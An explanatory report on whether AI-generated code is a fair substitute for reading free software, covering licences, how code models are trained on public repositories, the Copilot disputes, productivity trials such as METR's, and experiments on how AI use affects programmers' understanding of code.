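# Is AI-generated code a fair substitute for reading the free software it was trained on?

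## What is free software, and how does a model learn to write code from it?

Free software is software that anyone may run, study, change and share. Its authors publish the code, and for about four decades other programmers have learned from it, reused it and sent back corrections. Since 2021, many programmers have asked AI models for code instead. These models learned to program largely from public code, much of it free software, but programmers who use their answers seldom find out whose work those answers draw on. Whether generated code is a fair substitute for reading the original depends first on what programmers and authors exchange in each case.

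### Source code and the four freedoms

Programmers write software as source code, text in a language such as Python or C that a trained person can read. For many languages a second program, the compiler, translates the text into machine instructions, which computers run and people can hardly follow. Someone who has only the translated version can use the program but will struggle to see how it works or to repair it. The GNU Project's *What is Free Software?*, the founding definition in the field, therefore treats source code as the form of a program that developers prefer for making changes, and refuses the name to deliberately scrambled text. A program is free if its users have four freedoms:

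- Freedom 0: to run the program as they wish, for any purpose.
- Freedom 1: to study how it works and change it. This requires the source code.
- Freedom 2: to pass on copies.
- Freedom 3: to pass on their own changed versions. This requires the source code too.

The freedoms are numbered from zero because the list, which had three entries around 1990, left out the most basic one. When the project noticed the omission, it put that freedom first and kept the old numbers for the others.

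Code models bear most directly on freedom 1, the freedom to study and change a program. Anyone can still exercise that freedom because the source stays online, but models may replace the habit of doing so.

"Free" here refers to liberty, not price. Authors may sell copies of free software and businesses may build products on it, but a licence that makes users pay to exercise the four freedoms does not qualify as free. An author who chooses a free licence gives up, in advance, any general right to charge for study and reuse. A claim that AI companies owe these authors money therefore needs a basis other than lost licence fees. "Open source" reflects a different philosophy, but the GNU Project counts nearly all open-source programs as free, so "free software" can usually stand for both.

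### What the licences require

Under copyright, other people need the author's permission to copy code, and a licence gives that permission. Code posted publicly without a licence stays under full copyright. The developer Drew DeVault wrote in *GitHub Copilot and open source laundering* (2022) that free software "is not an unqualified gift".

Permissive licences, such as the MIT and BSD licences, allow almost any reuse, including in commercial products whose source code is secret, as long as the author's copyright notice and the licence text stay with the copy. Copyleft licences are stricter. The best known, the GNU General Public License (GPL), requires anyone who distributes a program based on the original to license the whole program on the same terms and supply its source code. A GPL project can include MIT code, but an MIT project can't offer GPL code under the MIT licence, because it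 would be granting permissions it doesn't have.

These duties begin when someone passes copies on. Reading the code creates none, and under the GNU Project's definition a user may change a program privately without telling anyone. The author is entitled to a notice and, under copyleft, to have later versions remain free, but bug reports, corrections, donations and job offers have always depended on goodwill.

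### How a model learns from repositories

A repository is a project's files together with the record of changes to them. GitHub, a hosting site that Microsoft owns, holds millions of repositories, and developers of code models begin by copying them in bulk. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek and colleagues, 2021) describes how OpenAI did this for its Codex models. OpenAI gathered Python files from 54 million public repositories, removed those that looked machine-made or had unusually long lines, and kept 159 gigabytes.

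Software then cuts the text into tokens, chunks of a few characters each, and the model's task is to predict every token from the ones before it. Anthropic's *Glossary* calls this stage pretraining. The model itself is a very large set of numbers, its parameters, from which a computer calculates a probability for each possible next token. Training compares that forecast with the token the author actually wrote. The penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the right token: about 0.7 if it gave one chance in two, 4.6 if it gave one in a hundred. An optimisation procedure shifts all the parameters slightly so as to lower the penalty, then does the same for the next batch, over billions or trillions of tokens. Nobody enters a rule that April has 30 days. Parameters that capture the fact predict date-handling code better, so training favours them. (Models can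 also reproduce some passages word for word, which raises the separate question of whether they have learned the code or stored it.)

Recent training recipes use much more than single files. *Priming Base Models for Agentic Post-Training* (Singhal, Jennings and colleagues, 2026) describes a training stage for NVIDIA's Nemotron models that uses whole repositories in 14 programming languages, with files that depend on each other placed side by side. A larger part of the training mixture, about 41 per cent, comes from pull requests, which are proposed changes that a project's maintainers discuss and then accept or refuse. NVIDIA collected 12.1 million accepted pull requests, along with bug reports and review comments where it could find them. The model receives the project as it stood before the change and learns to produce what the contributor wrote. This training draws on maintainers' explanations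 and arguments as well as their code.

Singhal and colleagues keep only permissively licensed material. They strip the licence headers from repository files and mask authors' names in commit histories, the logs of who changed what. Masking leaves a token in the text but sets its penalty to zero, so the model is not trained to write it. They also mask other things a model should not imitate, such as hashes and timestamps, which makes sense as engineering. But it is odd to select works whose main licence condition is that the author's notice stays with each copy, and then remove the notice. Whether that condition applies to training at all is a question of copyright law.

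After pretraining, developers fine-tune the model on examples of requests with good answers. Then comes reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever led to success. Free software also helps in grading these attempts. *The MiniMax-M2 Series* (2026), a report on another family of models, describes crawling permissively licensed GitHub repositories for pull requests that come with tests, because the tests show objectively whether an attempted change works.

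Some useful training material now comes from AI agents rather than people. Singhal and colleagues trained a model on 100 billion more tokens and tested it on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software problems to fix. Its score rose from 59.7 to 60.5 per cent when the added tokens included no recorded sessions of AI agents at work, and to 63.5 per cent when they included a small share of such sessions. The starting model had already learned from public code, so these figures do not measure how much of the final model's ability comes from the people who wrote that code.

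"Public" code is also a broader category than free software. The BigCode project, an open research collaboration, documented its training set in unusual detail, and *StarCoder 2 and The Stack v2* (Lozhkov, Li and colleagues, 2024) explains its choices. The team sorted files into permissively licensed, non-permissively licensed and unlicensed, and kept the permissive and unlicensed ones. They left out copyleft code because they were unsure how the copyleft community felt about training on it, and because there was relatively little of it. The set therefore omits a good deal of free software and includes files for which the team found no licence. BigCode also removed the code of developers who asked, and replaced usernames in discussions with numbers.

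### From a request to code

To generate code, a programmer gives the model some text, which the model continues token by token. In the Codex tests, the text was a function's name and a short description of its task, such as returning a list with every element increased by one. Codex solved 28.8 per cent of 164 such problems on the first attempt. By late 2025, the best models solved over 95 per cent of them, according to the survey *From Code Foundation Models to Agents and Applications* (2025).

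A model's context is the text it can refer to as it works. Anthropic's *Context windows* likens this to working memory and distinguishes it from the training data. The difference matters for credit because a model can cite the name and licence at the top of a file in its context, whereas training leaves no readable record in the parameters of which project contributed what. The first version of Copilot, GitHub's code assistant, drew its context from the open file and a few related ones, and cut off anything beyond a few hundred lines. Anthropic's documentation now describes contexts of a million tokens, so a model may well have a library's actual source in its context while it writes code.

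Tools also differ in how much of the work they do. A 2021-style code assistant completes a line or a function as the programmer types. A coding agent, such as Anthropic's Claude Code or Google's Gemini CLI, takes on a whole task, searching the files, picking libraries, editing code, running the tests and trying again.

### One date parser, two ways

Suppose a programmer writing a booking system in Python has to convert the dates customers type, such as "3 March 2027" or "03/04/27", into a standard format.

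She might search and find dateutil, a library that extends Python's own date module. If she opens its parser, she will see that "03/04" is ambiguous, that the library puts the month first by default, and that a setting called "dayfirst" reverses this. dateutil's *LICENSE* lists Gustavo Niemeyer, Tomi Pieviläinen, Yaron de Leeuw, Paul Ganssle and other contributors, with dates going back to 2003. The terms are permissive, with a BSD licence for the older code and a choice of BSD or Apache 2.0 for contributions since December 2017, according to dateutil's contributor list. Firefox's source code contains a copy of the dateutil package record, which includes a maintainer's name and contact address. She can install the whole library, or copy the parser and keep only what she needs.

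She can instead ask a model, which will write a short function to her description within seconds and explain it if she wants. The function may or may not handle an ambiguous date like "03/04" sensibly. She can find out by reading or testing the code, or she may find out when a customer arrives a month late because the function swapped the day and the month.

| | She reads and adapts dateutil | She asks a model for a parser |
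|---|---|---|
| What she gets | Tested code and its history, including the authors' answers to odd cases | Code fitted to her request, with an explanation on demand |
| What she knows of its origin | Names, licence, contact address | Usually nothing |
| What she owes | The notice, if she distributes a copy | Often a fee to the model's provider; any duty to authors is in dispute |
| What the authors get | Their notice in her product, perhaps a bug report or a correction | Nothing |
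| Where later fixes come from | The maintainers | Herself, or another request |

The left-hand column shows the old arrangement at its best, but many programmers install a library without opening any of its files. Someone who studies dateutil, closes it and writes her own parser from what she has understood owes its authors nothing. DeVault, a severe critic of code models, accepts that a person who applies the lessons but not the code does not create a derivative work.

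Coding agents also make the right-hand column less clear-cut. An agent given the same task may decide to install dateutil, which brings the names and the licence into her project, though she has never looked at them.

### The launch of Copilot and the first objections

GitHub released Copilot, built on OpenAI's Codex, as a technical preview on 29 June 2021. GitHub (2021) announced that it would help programmers without the need to "tediously tailor a search for answers on the internet". On the product page, *Your AI pair programmer*, GitHub wrote more bluntly, "Skip the docs and stop searching for examples." GitHub itself was promoting generated code as a substitute for reading. It also acknowledged Copilot's limits on the page, reporting that when it blanked out functions from well-tested open-source Python projects, Copilot filled them in correctly on the first try 43 per cent of the time.

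The Free Software Foundation, a charity that campaigns for software freedom, responded within a month. Robertson (2021), in *FSF-funded call for white papers on philosophical and legal questions around Copilot*, called the product "unacceptable and unjust" because it required a proprietary editor and did the user's computing on a server that the user did not control. The foundation was undecided about the training itself. It offered $500 for each paper it published on questions such as whether training counts as fair use, the US rule that permits some copying without permission.

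*If Software is My Copilot, Who Programmed My Software?* (Kühn, 2022), by Bradley Kühn of the Software Freedom Conservancy, a charity that supports free-software projects, cites GitHub's admission that the text of the GPL appeared more than 700,000 times in Copilot's training data. This almost proves that the data included copyleft code. GitHub's chief executive at the time, Nat Friedman, had declared that training on public data was fair use and that the output belonged to the user. Kühn knew of no court decision that settled the matter. He did not object to machine-written code as such, and could imagine a version in which the models, their data and their output were all free. He also suggested that GitHub could have built a search tool instead, which would lead programmers to the right lines in the right repository, where they could use the code under its licence.

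Criticism of Copilot sharpened in June 2022, when GitHub began to sell it. DeVault, who disclosed that he ran a competing company, accused GitHub of "laundering" free software into non-free products. He asked GitHub to let authors opt out or, better, opt in; tell users which licences applied; remove copyleft code unless the model itself became free software; and consider sharing its fees with the authors. BigCode's removals and NVIDIA's permissive-only filter have since gone some way towards meeting the requests about opting out and copyleft. Matthew Butterick, a lawyer and programmer who later helped bring a lawsuit over Copilot, complained in *This copilot is stupid and wants to kill me* that Copilot "completely severs the connection" between licensed inputs and outputs. He expected careful companies to ban such tools, and has since acknowledged that they did not.

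The Conservancy stopped using GitHub. In *Give Up GitHub*, Kühn and Gingerich (2022) listed three questions that the company had left unanswered for a year: what case law supported its position, which repositories and licences were in the training data, and why Microsoft had not included the source of Windows and Office if training on any code was harmless. GitHub replied that discussion seemed unlikely to change the Conservancy's stance. The Windows question is awkward for Microsoft, but it proves less than Kühn and Gingerich suggest, because a company can believe that training on published code is lawful and still keep its secrets out of a model that might leak them. In making that defence, though, Microsoft would concede that a model's output can contain the original code.

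### Three senses of "fair substitute"

Critics and defenders of Copilot often misunderstood each other because they used "fair" in several senses. Generated code is an *adequate* substitute if it gives the programmer what reading free software gave her, including any understanding as well as a working program. It is a *lawful* substitute if the training and the output respect copyright and licences. It is a *just* substitute if the software's authors get what they are owed, which could be more or less than the law grants them.

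Early disputes over Copilot show that whether generated code is legal, whether it is good, and whether it is fair to the original programmers are separate questions. DeVault reproduces an example in which a user got Copilot to write out a famous GPL-licensed function for inverse square roots, under the wrong licence. The code was adequate, but Kühn thought it infringement on its face. Butterick asked for a test of whether a number is prime and got a beginner's loop that tries every possible divisor and accepts 1 as a prime. That loop probably violates no one's rights, but it is bad code. Robertson acknowledged that it might all be legal and that activists could still find something "fundamentally unfair" in a proprietary company building a service on their work. Paying the programmers might answer that complaint, but it would not correct the prime test, and without their permission it would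 not by itself make an infringing copy lawful.

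## Do code assistants make programmers faster?

A substitute for reading free software has to give programmers working code, and the usual argument for code assistants is that they provide it faster. By early 2026 they probably did for most of their users, but how much faster is uncertain. Results from randomised trials range from 56 per cent less time on a task to 19 per cent more, and trials on real work became harder to run as programmers grew unwilling to work without AI.

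Part of the spread in results comes from what researchers measure. Some studies measure how long a programmer takes to finish a set task. Others count output, such as lines of code, commits (saved changes to a project) or pull requests. Output is easier to collect because hosting sites record it automatically, but it can rise without anyone getting more done. A 200-line date parser does no more than a 50-line one if both handle the same dates, and a programmer can split one change into three pull requests. The two measures also give different percentages for the same gain, since finishing 26 per cent more tasks in the same hours means spending about 21 per cent less time on each.

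### The first trials of Copilot

Peng, Kalliamvakou and colleagues hired 95 freelance programmers through the website Upwork in May and June 2022, just before GitHub put Copilot on general sale (*The Impact of AI on Developer Productivity*, 2023). Each had to write a toy web server in JavaScript that read requests and returned the right file or error message. The work was finished when the server passed twelve tests, which the participants could see. Pay ranged from $20 for the slowest to $160 for anyone who finished within half an hour.

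Forty-five of the programmers, chosen at random, used Copilot. The other 50 worked without it but could search the web and consult Stack Overflow, a site where programmers answer each other's questions. This comparison resembles the choice in the date-parser example between asking a model and looking up what other people have written. Thirty-five people in each group finished, taking an average of 71 minutes with Copilot and 161 without. That is a reduction of 55.8 per cent, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 21 to 89 per cent.

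*The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work* (Cui, Demirer and colleagues, 2025) analysed three experiments that companies ran in 2022 and 2023 while deciding how widely to adopt Copilot. Microsoft offered it to about half of 1,746 developers, and Accenture to 61 per cent of 320 developers in Southeast Asia. An unnamed electronics manufacturer invited 3,054 developers to use it, in random order over two months. The developers carried on with their ordinary jobs, and the main outcome was the number of pull requests each completed per week.

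Many developers ignored the offer. At Microsoft, only 8.5 per cent of the chosen group signed up in the first two weeks, and the share reached 42.5 per cent only after two reminder emails months later. Cui and colleagues therefore estimated the effect on people who used the tool, in essence by dividing the difference in output between the groups by the difference in use. If an offer raises a group's output by 10 per cent, and 40 per cent of the group take it up, the users must have gained 25 per cent, provided the offer did not change anyone else's output.

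By this estimate, Copilot users completed 26.08 per cent more pull requests. The standard error was 10.3 points, so the 95 per cent interval runs from roughly 6 to 46 per cent. The interval is wide because developers' output is so irregular. At Microsoft, a developer completed no pull requests in about six weeks out of ten. Commits rose by 13.55 per cent, too small an increase to distinguish from chance. The estimate pools 4,867 people, fewer than the companies enrolled, partly because Cui and colleagues removed over 200 people from the Microsoft sample, most of whom were not software developers. The abstract of the journal version of *The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work* adds a warning that the results vary across the three experiments.

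Microsoft's experiment ended early, in April 2023. Developers in the control group had heard about AI assistants and wanted Copilot too.

### Sixteen developers on their own projects

METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, ran the trial that did most to challenge the optimistic view. In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) objected to both kinds of earlier evidence. Writing a basic web server is unlike most software work, and the result probably resembles much of the code that models train on. Pull requests are real work, but nobody fixes their size before counting them.

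METR recruited 16 experienced developers from large, popular open-source projects to do work they wanted to do anyway. On average, the developers had spent five years on their project and made 1,500 commits to it, and the projects had 1.1 million lines of code. Each developer listed tasks, such as bugs to fix or features to add, and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin toss then decided whether the developer could use AI on that task. When AI was allowed, developers could use any tool, or none, and they mostly chose Cursor, an AI code editor, with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet models. METR paid them $150 an hour. The developers reported their own times, including time spent on changes that reviewers asked for, and typically recorded their screens as they worked.

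They completed 246 tasks, averaging two hours each, with the tools of February to June 2025. With AI allowed, tasks took 19 per cent longer, with an interval from 2 to 39 per cent longer. (The raw averages differed by 34 per cent, but by the developers' own forecasts the AI tasks happened to be slightly harder, and the lower figure corrects for that.)

The developers had expected AI to speed them up, and afterwards they still believed it had. For a task that takes 100 minutes without AI, they forecast 76 minutes with it and afterwards estimated 80, but the measured figure was 119. Outside experts did worse, with economists predicting 61 minutes and machine-learning specialists 62. The developers misjudged the effect of AI, but they were decent at predicting how long a job would take, and their forecasts correlated with actual times at about 0.6.

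Screen recordings partly explain this. With AI allowed, developers spent a smaller share of their time writing code and searching for or reading information, and a larger share writing prompts, waiting, checking the model's output, and doing nothing visible on screen. Some said the work took less effort, which may well have made it feel quicker. But programmers can also underestimate the tool's benefit. Peng's freelancers estimated that Copilot raised their productivity by 35 per cent, well below the measured gain. Surveys in which programmers report feeling faster are therefore weak evidence that they are faster, and there is no standard way to correct for the error.

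Becker and colleagues examined 21 possible causes of the slowdown and found some support for five. Developers were over-optimistic about the tools, and people who expect a tool to help may go on using it when it doesn't. The models were also unreliable. Developers accepted fewer than 44 per cent of the suggestions, and most reported making major changes to clean up the code. The projects were large and complicated, and the models lacked unwritten knowledge about how things were done there. The slowdown was also greater on tasks the developers knew well.

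That familiarity matters a good deal when comparing generating code with reading it, because these programmers had already read the code and written a fair amount of it. Someone who opens an unfamiliar project or starts a new one may have much more to gain, and Becker and colleagues say their results are compatible with large speedups there. They also thought better models might change the result, perhaps soon. The trial was small and its confidence interval only just excludes zero, but it is still good evidence that skilled people could lose time with the tools of early 2025 without noticing.

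### Why the follow-up trial probably understates the gain

METR began a second trial with newer tools in August 2025 and published the results in February (METR 2026). It covered 57 developers, 143 repositories and more than 800 tasks. For the ten developers who had taken part in the first trial, AI changed completion time by an estimated -18 per cent, with an interval from -38 to +9. For the 47 new recruits, the estimate was -4 per cent, with an interval from -15 to +9.

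A minus sign here means less time. METR's own wording, a "speedup of -18%", is easy to misread, and some accounts have taken it to mean a second slowdown. Both estimates suggest faster work, but both intervals include zero.

METR considers the figures unreliable because the people and tasks with the most to gain from AI were the most likely to be missing from the study. More developers than before declined to take part because they would have had to do half their work without AI. Of those METR surveyed, 30 to 50 per cent said they had held back some tasks for the same reason. One avoided submitting tasks that would take two hours with AI but twenty without it.

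A trial can underestimate how much time AI saves if developers leave out tasks they don't want to do by hand. Suppose a developer has ten tasks that would each take 100 minutes by hand. With AI, eight of them take 95 minutes each and the other two take 20, so her average is 80 minutes, a saving of 20 per cent. If she leaves those two off her list because she doesn't want to do them by hand, the researchers will record a saving of only 5 per cent. They will miss three-quarters of the gain even if they randomise properly and time every task correctly.

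A study can also underestimate the time AI saves if the developers who benefit most don't take part. For example, four developers might each have a task that takes 100 minutes without AI. With AI, three of them take 95 minutes and the fourth takes 35, so together they save 20 per cent. If the fourth declines to join because she won't give up her AI tools, the estimate drops to 5 per cent.

Some developers were also less likely to finish a task when they were randomly assigned to do it without AI, and one finished none of those tasks. If the abandoned tasks were the slow ones, the remaining work without AI looks faster than it should. Other developers let an agent run while they worked on something else, and then had trouble saying how long the task had taken. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, so developers gave up less money by refusing. It thinks the true speedup is probably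 larger than its estimates, and calls its data "only very weak evidence" of how much things had improved since early 2025. That seems right, because the likely direction of the bias is clear but its size can't be determined from the data.

Michels, Abu Ghazaleh and colleagues (2026) conjecture in *Vibe Coding*, a review of the field, that AI saves people time when they write something new, but saves little or even slows them down in old, established projects. This could reconcile the trials, since Peng used a toy server and METR used million-line projects. The reviewers acknowledge that none of the researchers they cite set out to test the idea. METR's second trial provides little support for it, since the new recruits, some of whom worked on smaller and younger projects, showed the smaller saving. But the intervals overlap so much that this is hardly evidence against it either.

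### Counting output at work and in public

When random assignment fails, researchers can observe what programmers do on their own. This gives them far more data, but programmers who take up a tool differ from those who don't.

Daniotti et al. (2026), in *Who is using AI to code?*, first estimated how much code AI was writing. They trained a program to tell human from AI-written Python functions. The human examples came mostly from 2018, before capable code models existed. For the AI examples, one model described each human function in English and a second wrote a new function from the description. Given one function of each kind, the program picks out the AI-written one about 96 per cent of the time. They applied it to code from over 30 million commits by 160,097 developers on GitHub, and estimated that by the end of 2024 AI was writing 29 per cent of Python functions in the United States.

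The researchers then compared each American developer's output across different quarters. A rise in AI use from zero to 29 per cent was associated with 3.6 per cent more commits. That is far below the gains in the Copilot trials. It is probably an underestimate, because the detector's misclassifications of functions make heavy and light users look more alike.

Agents were associated with a larger gain at Microsoft. In *Adoption and Impact of Command-Line AI Coding Agents*, Murphy-Hill, Butler and Savelieva (2026) followed the company's rollout of Claude Code and GitHub's Copilot CLI, agents that programmers run from a text terminal, between 5 January and 29 April 2026. They estimated that early adopters merged 24.0 per cent more pull requests than they would have without agents, with an interval from 14.5 to 33.7 per cent. They based the estimate on 15 months of earlier records and the output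 of colleagues who never used either tool. Microsoft's engineers had already had Copilot in their editors for years, so this gain is in addition to any from the older assistant.

As a check, Murphy-Hill and colleagues reran the calculation as if the rollout had happened in October 2025. They got a change of -1.1 per cent, close to zero, as hoped. The check can't rule out every other explanation. If engineers took up agents in January because a busy project was starting, the calculation would attribute the project's effect to the agents. Murphy-Hill and colleagues disclose that they work for Microsoft, which sells AI tools and owns GitHub. They found that Copilot CLI users gained about twice as much as Claude Code users, 24.9 per cent compared with 11.4 per cent. Their survey of engineers did not explain the difference, and someone outside the company should repeat the comparison before anyone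 relies on it.

Engineers also merged 50.1 per cent more pull requests in weeks when they used agents on five or more days than in their own weeks without them. But those may just have been busier weeks, or weeks with easier work. *GitHub Copilot and Developer Productivity* (Heilman, Kyllo and Murphy-Hill, 2026) addresses this concern using 43 weeks of data on 16,223 Microsoft engineers who had the ordinary Copilot. According to Murphy-Hill and colleagues, the gains remained after the analysis accounted for how much effort people put in.

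Researchers disagree about who benefits. In Peng's experiment and the company trials, less experienced programmers gained more. At Microsoft in 2026, junior engineers and senior managers had the larger gains. Daniotti et al. found the reverse among open-source programmers. Newcomers used AI for 37 per cent of their code and showed no significant gain, while experienced developers used it less and accounted for the whole effect. Daniotti et al. suggest that experienced people spot the AI's mistakes faster. In a company, a senior colleague often catches these mistakes at review, which might explain why juniors there appear to do better, but nobody has tested this.

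### Warnings and complexity

Faster work is of little benefit if the code is worse. *Speed at the Cost of Quality* (He, Miller and colleagues, 2025) searched GitHub for projects with a Cursor configuration file and treated the file's first appearance as the date of adoption. It compared 806 such projects with 1,380 similar ones that never adopted Cursor, and attributed to Cursor only the change beyond that in the similar projects over the same months. *AI IDEs or Autonomous Agents?* (Agarwal, He and Vasilescu, 2026) applied the same method to coding agents, separating 401 projects with no sign of earlier AI tools from 117 that had already used an AI editor.

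Both teams measured quality with software that scans code without running it. The software warns about likely faults and scores complexity, which is roughly how hard the code is for a person to follow.

| Average change after adoption | Cursor (He and colleagues) | Agents as first AI tool (Agarwal and colleagues) | Agents after an AI editor (Agarwal and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commits | +2.6%* | +36.3% | +3.1%* |
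| Lines added | +28.6% | +76.6% | -6.3%* |
| Warnings | +30.3% | +17.7% | +19.0%* |
| Complexity | +41.6% | +34.9% | +42.9% |

*Too uncertain to distinguish from no change.

The averages don't show how long the gains lasted. In the first month with Cursor, projects added three to five times as many lines as they otherwise would have. After two months the gain had disappeared, but the extra warnings and complexity remained. At Microsoft the gain from agents lasted the full four months. Murphy-Hill and colleagues think the difference may be due to newer tools or to their following individual engineers, since a project's average can fall as less committed users join in.

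Bigger programs get more warnings whoever writes them, and once He and colleagues adjusted for the size of each project, Cursor had no clear effect on the number of warnings. Complexity was still 9 per cent higher. He and colleagues estimate that complex code slows later work, but complexity would have to triple to cancel Cursor's boost, so they suspect that many developers tried the tool, got frustrated and gave it up. In the projects that already had an AI editor, complexity was rising two months before the agents arrived, so agents can't be the whole cause there. The two papers share three authors and most of a method, so the second doesn't independently confirm the first.

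Fang, Zhang and colleagues' *From Conversation to Contribution* (2026) was milder, finding no broad decline in code quality, or in the share of pull requests merged, after developers began using AI. It drew on 13,360 AI chat sessions that developers had stored in 1,356 public repositories, and developers who publish their chats may be unusually careful. Even so, the 25 who answered a survey expected other people's AI-generated code to be harder to maintain than their own, which is a concern for the maintainers who review it.

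### Speed and the worth of the training code

None of these researchers measured whether the people who use the software were better off. A company can merge a quarter more pull requests and still ship features its users don't want. Daniotti et al. value AI's contribution to American code at $23 billion to $38 billion a year. They get this figure by applying their 3.6 per cent to what employers spend on coding labour, assuming that the extra commits are worth as much as the old ones. The cost of the tools also reduces any gain. Michels and colleagues describe three developers who ran about a hundred agents at once and incurred a $1.3 million bill with OpenAI in thirty days.

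Neither a speedup nor a slowdown measures what the model's training code is worth, because the programmers without AI had free software too. Peng's control group could look up anything on the web, and METR's developers were working inside free-software projects whether or not they were allowed to use AI. Each trial compared people who drew on earlier programmers' work partly through a model with people who drew on it by other means, so the difference in their speed doesn't include whatever both groups got from that work.

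Suppose the programmer with the booking system needs 60 minutes to find and adapt dateutil, but only 40 minutes if she uses a model. A trial would record a saving of 20 minutes. If nobody had ever published code for handling dates, she might have needed two weeks, and a model with no such code to learn from might not have helped her much. Published code has saved her nearly all of those two weeks, and the trial would measure almost none of that saving. If the model had slowed her down to 70 minutes, dateutil would have been worth just as much to her.

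A speedup also doesn't show how much of a model's ability comes from free software rather than computing power, the company's engineers or reinforcement learning. To find out, a company would have to train the same model again without the free software and time programmers with both versions. Even then, the test would measure the value of the whole collection, not of any one author's share. A model trained on everything except dateutil could still learn about ambiguous dates from other projects, so the measured loss would be close to zero. The same would be true of removing most other projects one at a time, although a model trained without any of them might hardly be able to program.

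## What does a programmer learn from reading source that generated code does not teach?

A programmer who reads the source of a working program can get four things from it besides the program itself:

- how its authors solved the problem, including difficulties she hadn't thought of
- enough understanding to check whether the code is right for her case
- enough understanding to change it when her needs change
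- the names of the people who wrote it and the terms on which she may use it

A programmer can read generated code as she would any other source code, but people who generate code with AI may never study it. Several recent experiments test how much they understand. Most compare AI users with people who wrote the code themselves, and few with people who read free software, so the evidence on this report's main question is indirect.

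### The Trio experiment

Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, ran a randomised experiment for Anthropic with 52 programmers. All used Python at least once a week, but none had used Trio, a Python library for programs that do several things at once. They had 35 minutes to write both a timer that printed every passing second while other functions ran and a function that fetched records and handled missing ones. Everyone received starter code and short notes on the Trio concepts they needed. Half also had a chat assistant that could see their code and would write the whole solution if asked. Everyone then took a 14-question quiz without AI.

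The group without AI averaged 67 per cent on the quiz and the AI group averaged 50 per cent. Anthropic's *How AI assistance impacts the formation of coding skills* (2026) describes this as "17% lower", but the gap is 17 percentage points, or about a quarter of the score of the group without AI. The AI group finished roughly two minutes sooner, too small a gap to distinguish from chance, though four people without AI ran out of time on the second task and nobody with AI did. The gap in scores was widest on debugging questions and narrowest on questions about reading code. Shen and Tamkin suggest that both groups had read similar amounts of Trio code, but the people without AI had made more mistakes and had to work out what was wrong.

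How people used the assistant made a large difference. Shen and Tamkin watched the screen recordings and sorted 24 of the AI users into six groups:

| Use of the assistant | People | Average time | Average quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write everything | 4 | 19.5 min | 39% |
| Asked a question or two, then had it write everything | 4 | 22 min | 35% |
| Had it check and fix their code repeatedly | 4 | 31 min | 24% |
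| Asked only about concepts and wrote the code themselves | 7 | 22 min | 65% |
| Asked for code and an explanation together | 3 | 24 min | 68% |
| Had it write the code, then asked how the code worked | 2 | 24 min | 86% |

The twelve people in the bottom three rows averaged about 69 per cent, slightly more than the group without AI, while the other twelve averaged about 33. But the 86 per cent comes from two people, and participants chose how to use the assistant, so those who asked for explanations may have been keener or better programmers to begin with.

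The experiment is limited evidence about reading source, because neither group had to read Trio's own code. The people without AI learned from brief notes and their own mistakes. The quiz also came straight after the tasks, so it didn't measure how much people remembered later. Anthropic expects coding agents to have a larger effect than this chat assistant, because they require even less work from the user.

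Other research suggests that AI can help people learn. In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (2026), which is not about programming, students who studied without AI improved their test scores by about one standard deviation, and access to AI added roughly a quarter of that. A smaller gain remained a week later. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) compares that result with Shen and Tamkin's and finds a similar split among AI users. Students who asked for explanations gained most, while those who had the assistant generate text lost their gains once they had to work without it. It also describes trials with 1,222 participants in which AI improved people's immediate work but harmed their later work without it, mainly when they had asked for solutions rather than hints. These comparisons have the same weakness as the table, but they agree across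 different subjects.

### Checking the code and changing it later

Oertel, Klünder and Hebig (2026), in *The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development*, tested whether people could find faults in code they had produced. Each of the 35 participants (students, academics and developers) wrote one short Java method by hand and another with a chat model. For a third task, they only read the description. The experimenter then planted faults in both methods and in a ready-made solution to the third task, and the participants had to find them by reading the code.

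The programmers found 88.5 per cent of the faults in code they had written themselves, 80 per cent in code they had produced with the model, and 66.9 per cent in code they had never seen. Using the model cut their average programming time from nearly 25 minutes to under 15, and they spent only half a minute longer looking for faults afterwards. For methods this small, that trade-off is worthwhile if someone else will also check the work. If not, the harm from missing one fault in five instead of one in nine may outweigh the ten minutes saved.

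People checked ready-made code they had not seen before less well than code they had asked a model to write, which counts against reading free software instead. Presumably, prompting the model had made them think about the problem. One of the three ready-made solutions came from Apache Commons Lang, a free software library, and a model had written the other two. One participant said that human-written code was easier to understand and gave the unseen solution as an example, not knowing that a model had written it. Still, participants saw the ready-made code without the tests, comments and past discussions available in a public project.

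Balepur, Baumler and colleagues (2026), in *(Im)Paired Programming*, came closer to the choice many programmers face between letting an agent do the work and adapting an example they have found. They asked 54 computer science students to build a web version of noughts and crosses with altered rules. One group had an agent that edited their files. The other group had a chatbot that gave only generic examples of up to five lines, much like Stack Overflow answers, and had to fit these into their own code.

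The agent group finished sooner and met more of the requirements than the chatbot group, but scored more than 0.8 standard deviations lower on questions about their own code. Agent users who approved the changes file by file averaged 78 per cent on these questions, compared with 62 per cent for those who let changes through by sending another prompt. The file-by-file reviewers were few and knew more about web programming beforehand, but they still scored below the chatbot group's average. In this experiment, students learned more from adapting snippets than from reviewing an agent's work.

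The students then had 20 minutes to add features, such as a reset button, without the agent. Those who had used the agent did slightly better, because they started from more complete programs. When Balepur and colleagues compared students whose first versions were equally good, the ones who had used the agent did worse.

Other people may find AI-assisted code no harder to change than handwritten code. In *Echoes of AI* (Borg, Hewett and colleagues, 2025), an experiment with 151 participants, nearly all of them professionals, one set of developers extended a Java web application with or without AI. New developers then extended the results without AI. Those given AI-assisted code did not differ significantly from the others in how long they took or in the quality of their code. This fits poorly with the lasting rise in complexity that He and colleagues found after projects adopted Cursor, but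 Borg and colleagues tested the tools of late 2024 on a single application, before agents were common. The new developers hadn't written either version, so the experiment couldn't measure whether using AI leaves programmers knowing less about their own code. Together with Balepur's results, this suggests that the main loss may be in what the programmer knows rather than in the code.

### How many people read what they accept?

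The computer scientist Andrej Karpathy coined the term "vibe coding" in February 2025 for building software by describing it to an AI and paying little attention to the code. Michels and colleagues follow the programmer Simon Willison in not counting it as vibe coding when someone has reviewed, tested and understood every generated line. Vibe coders judge a program mainly by running it. Running it will expose a crash, but it won't reveal that a date parser fails on dates the programmer didn't try.

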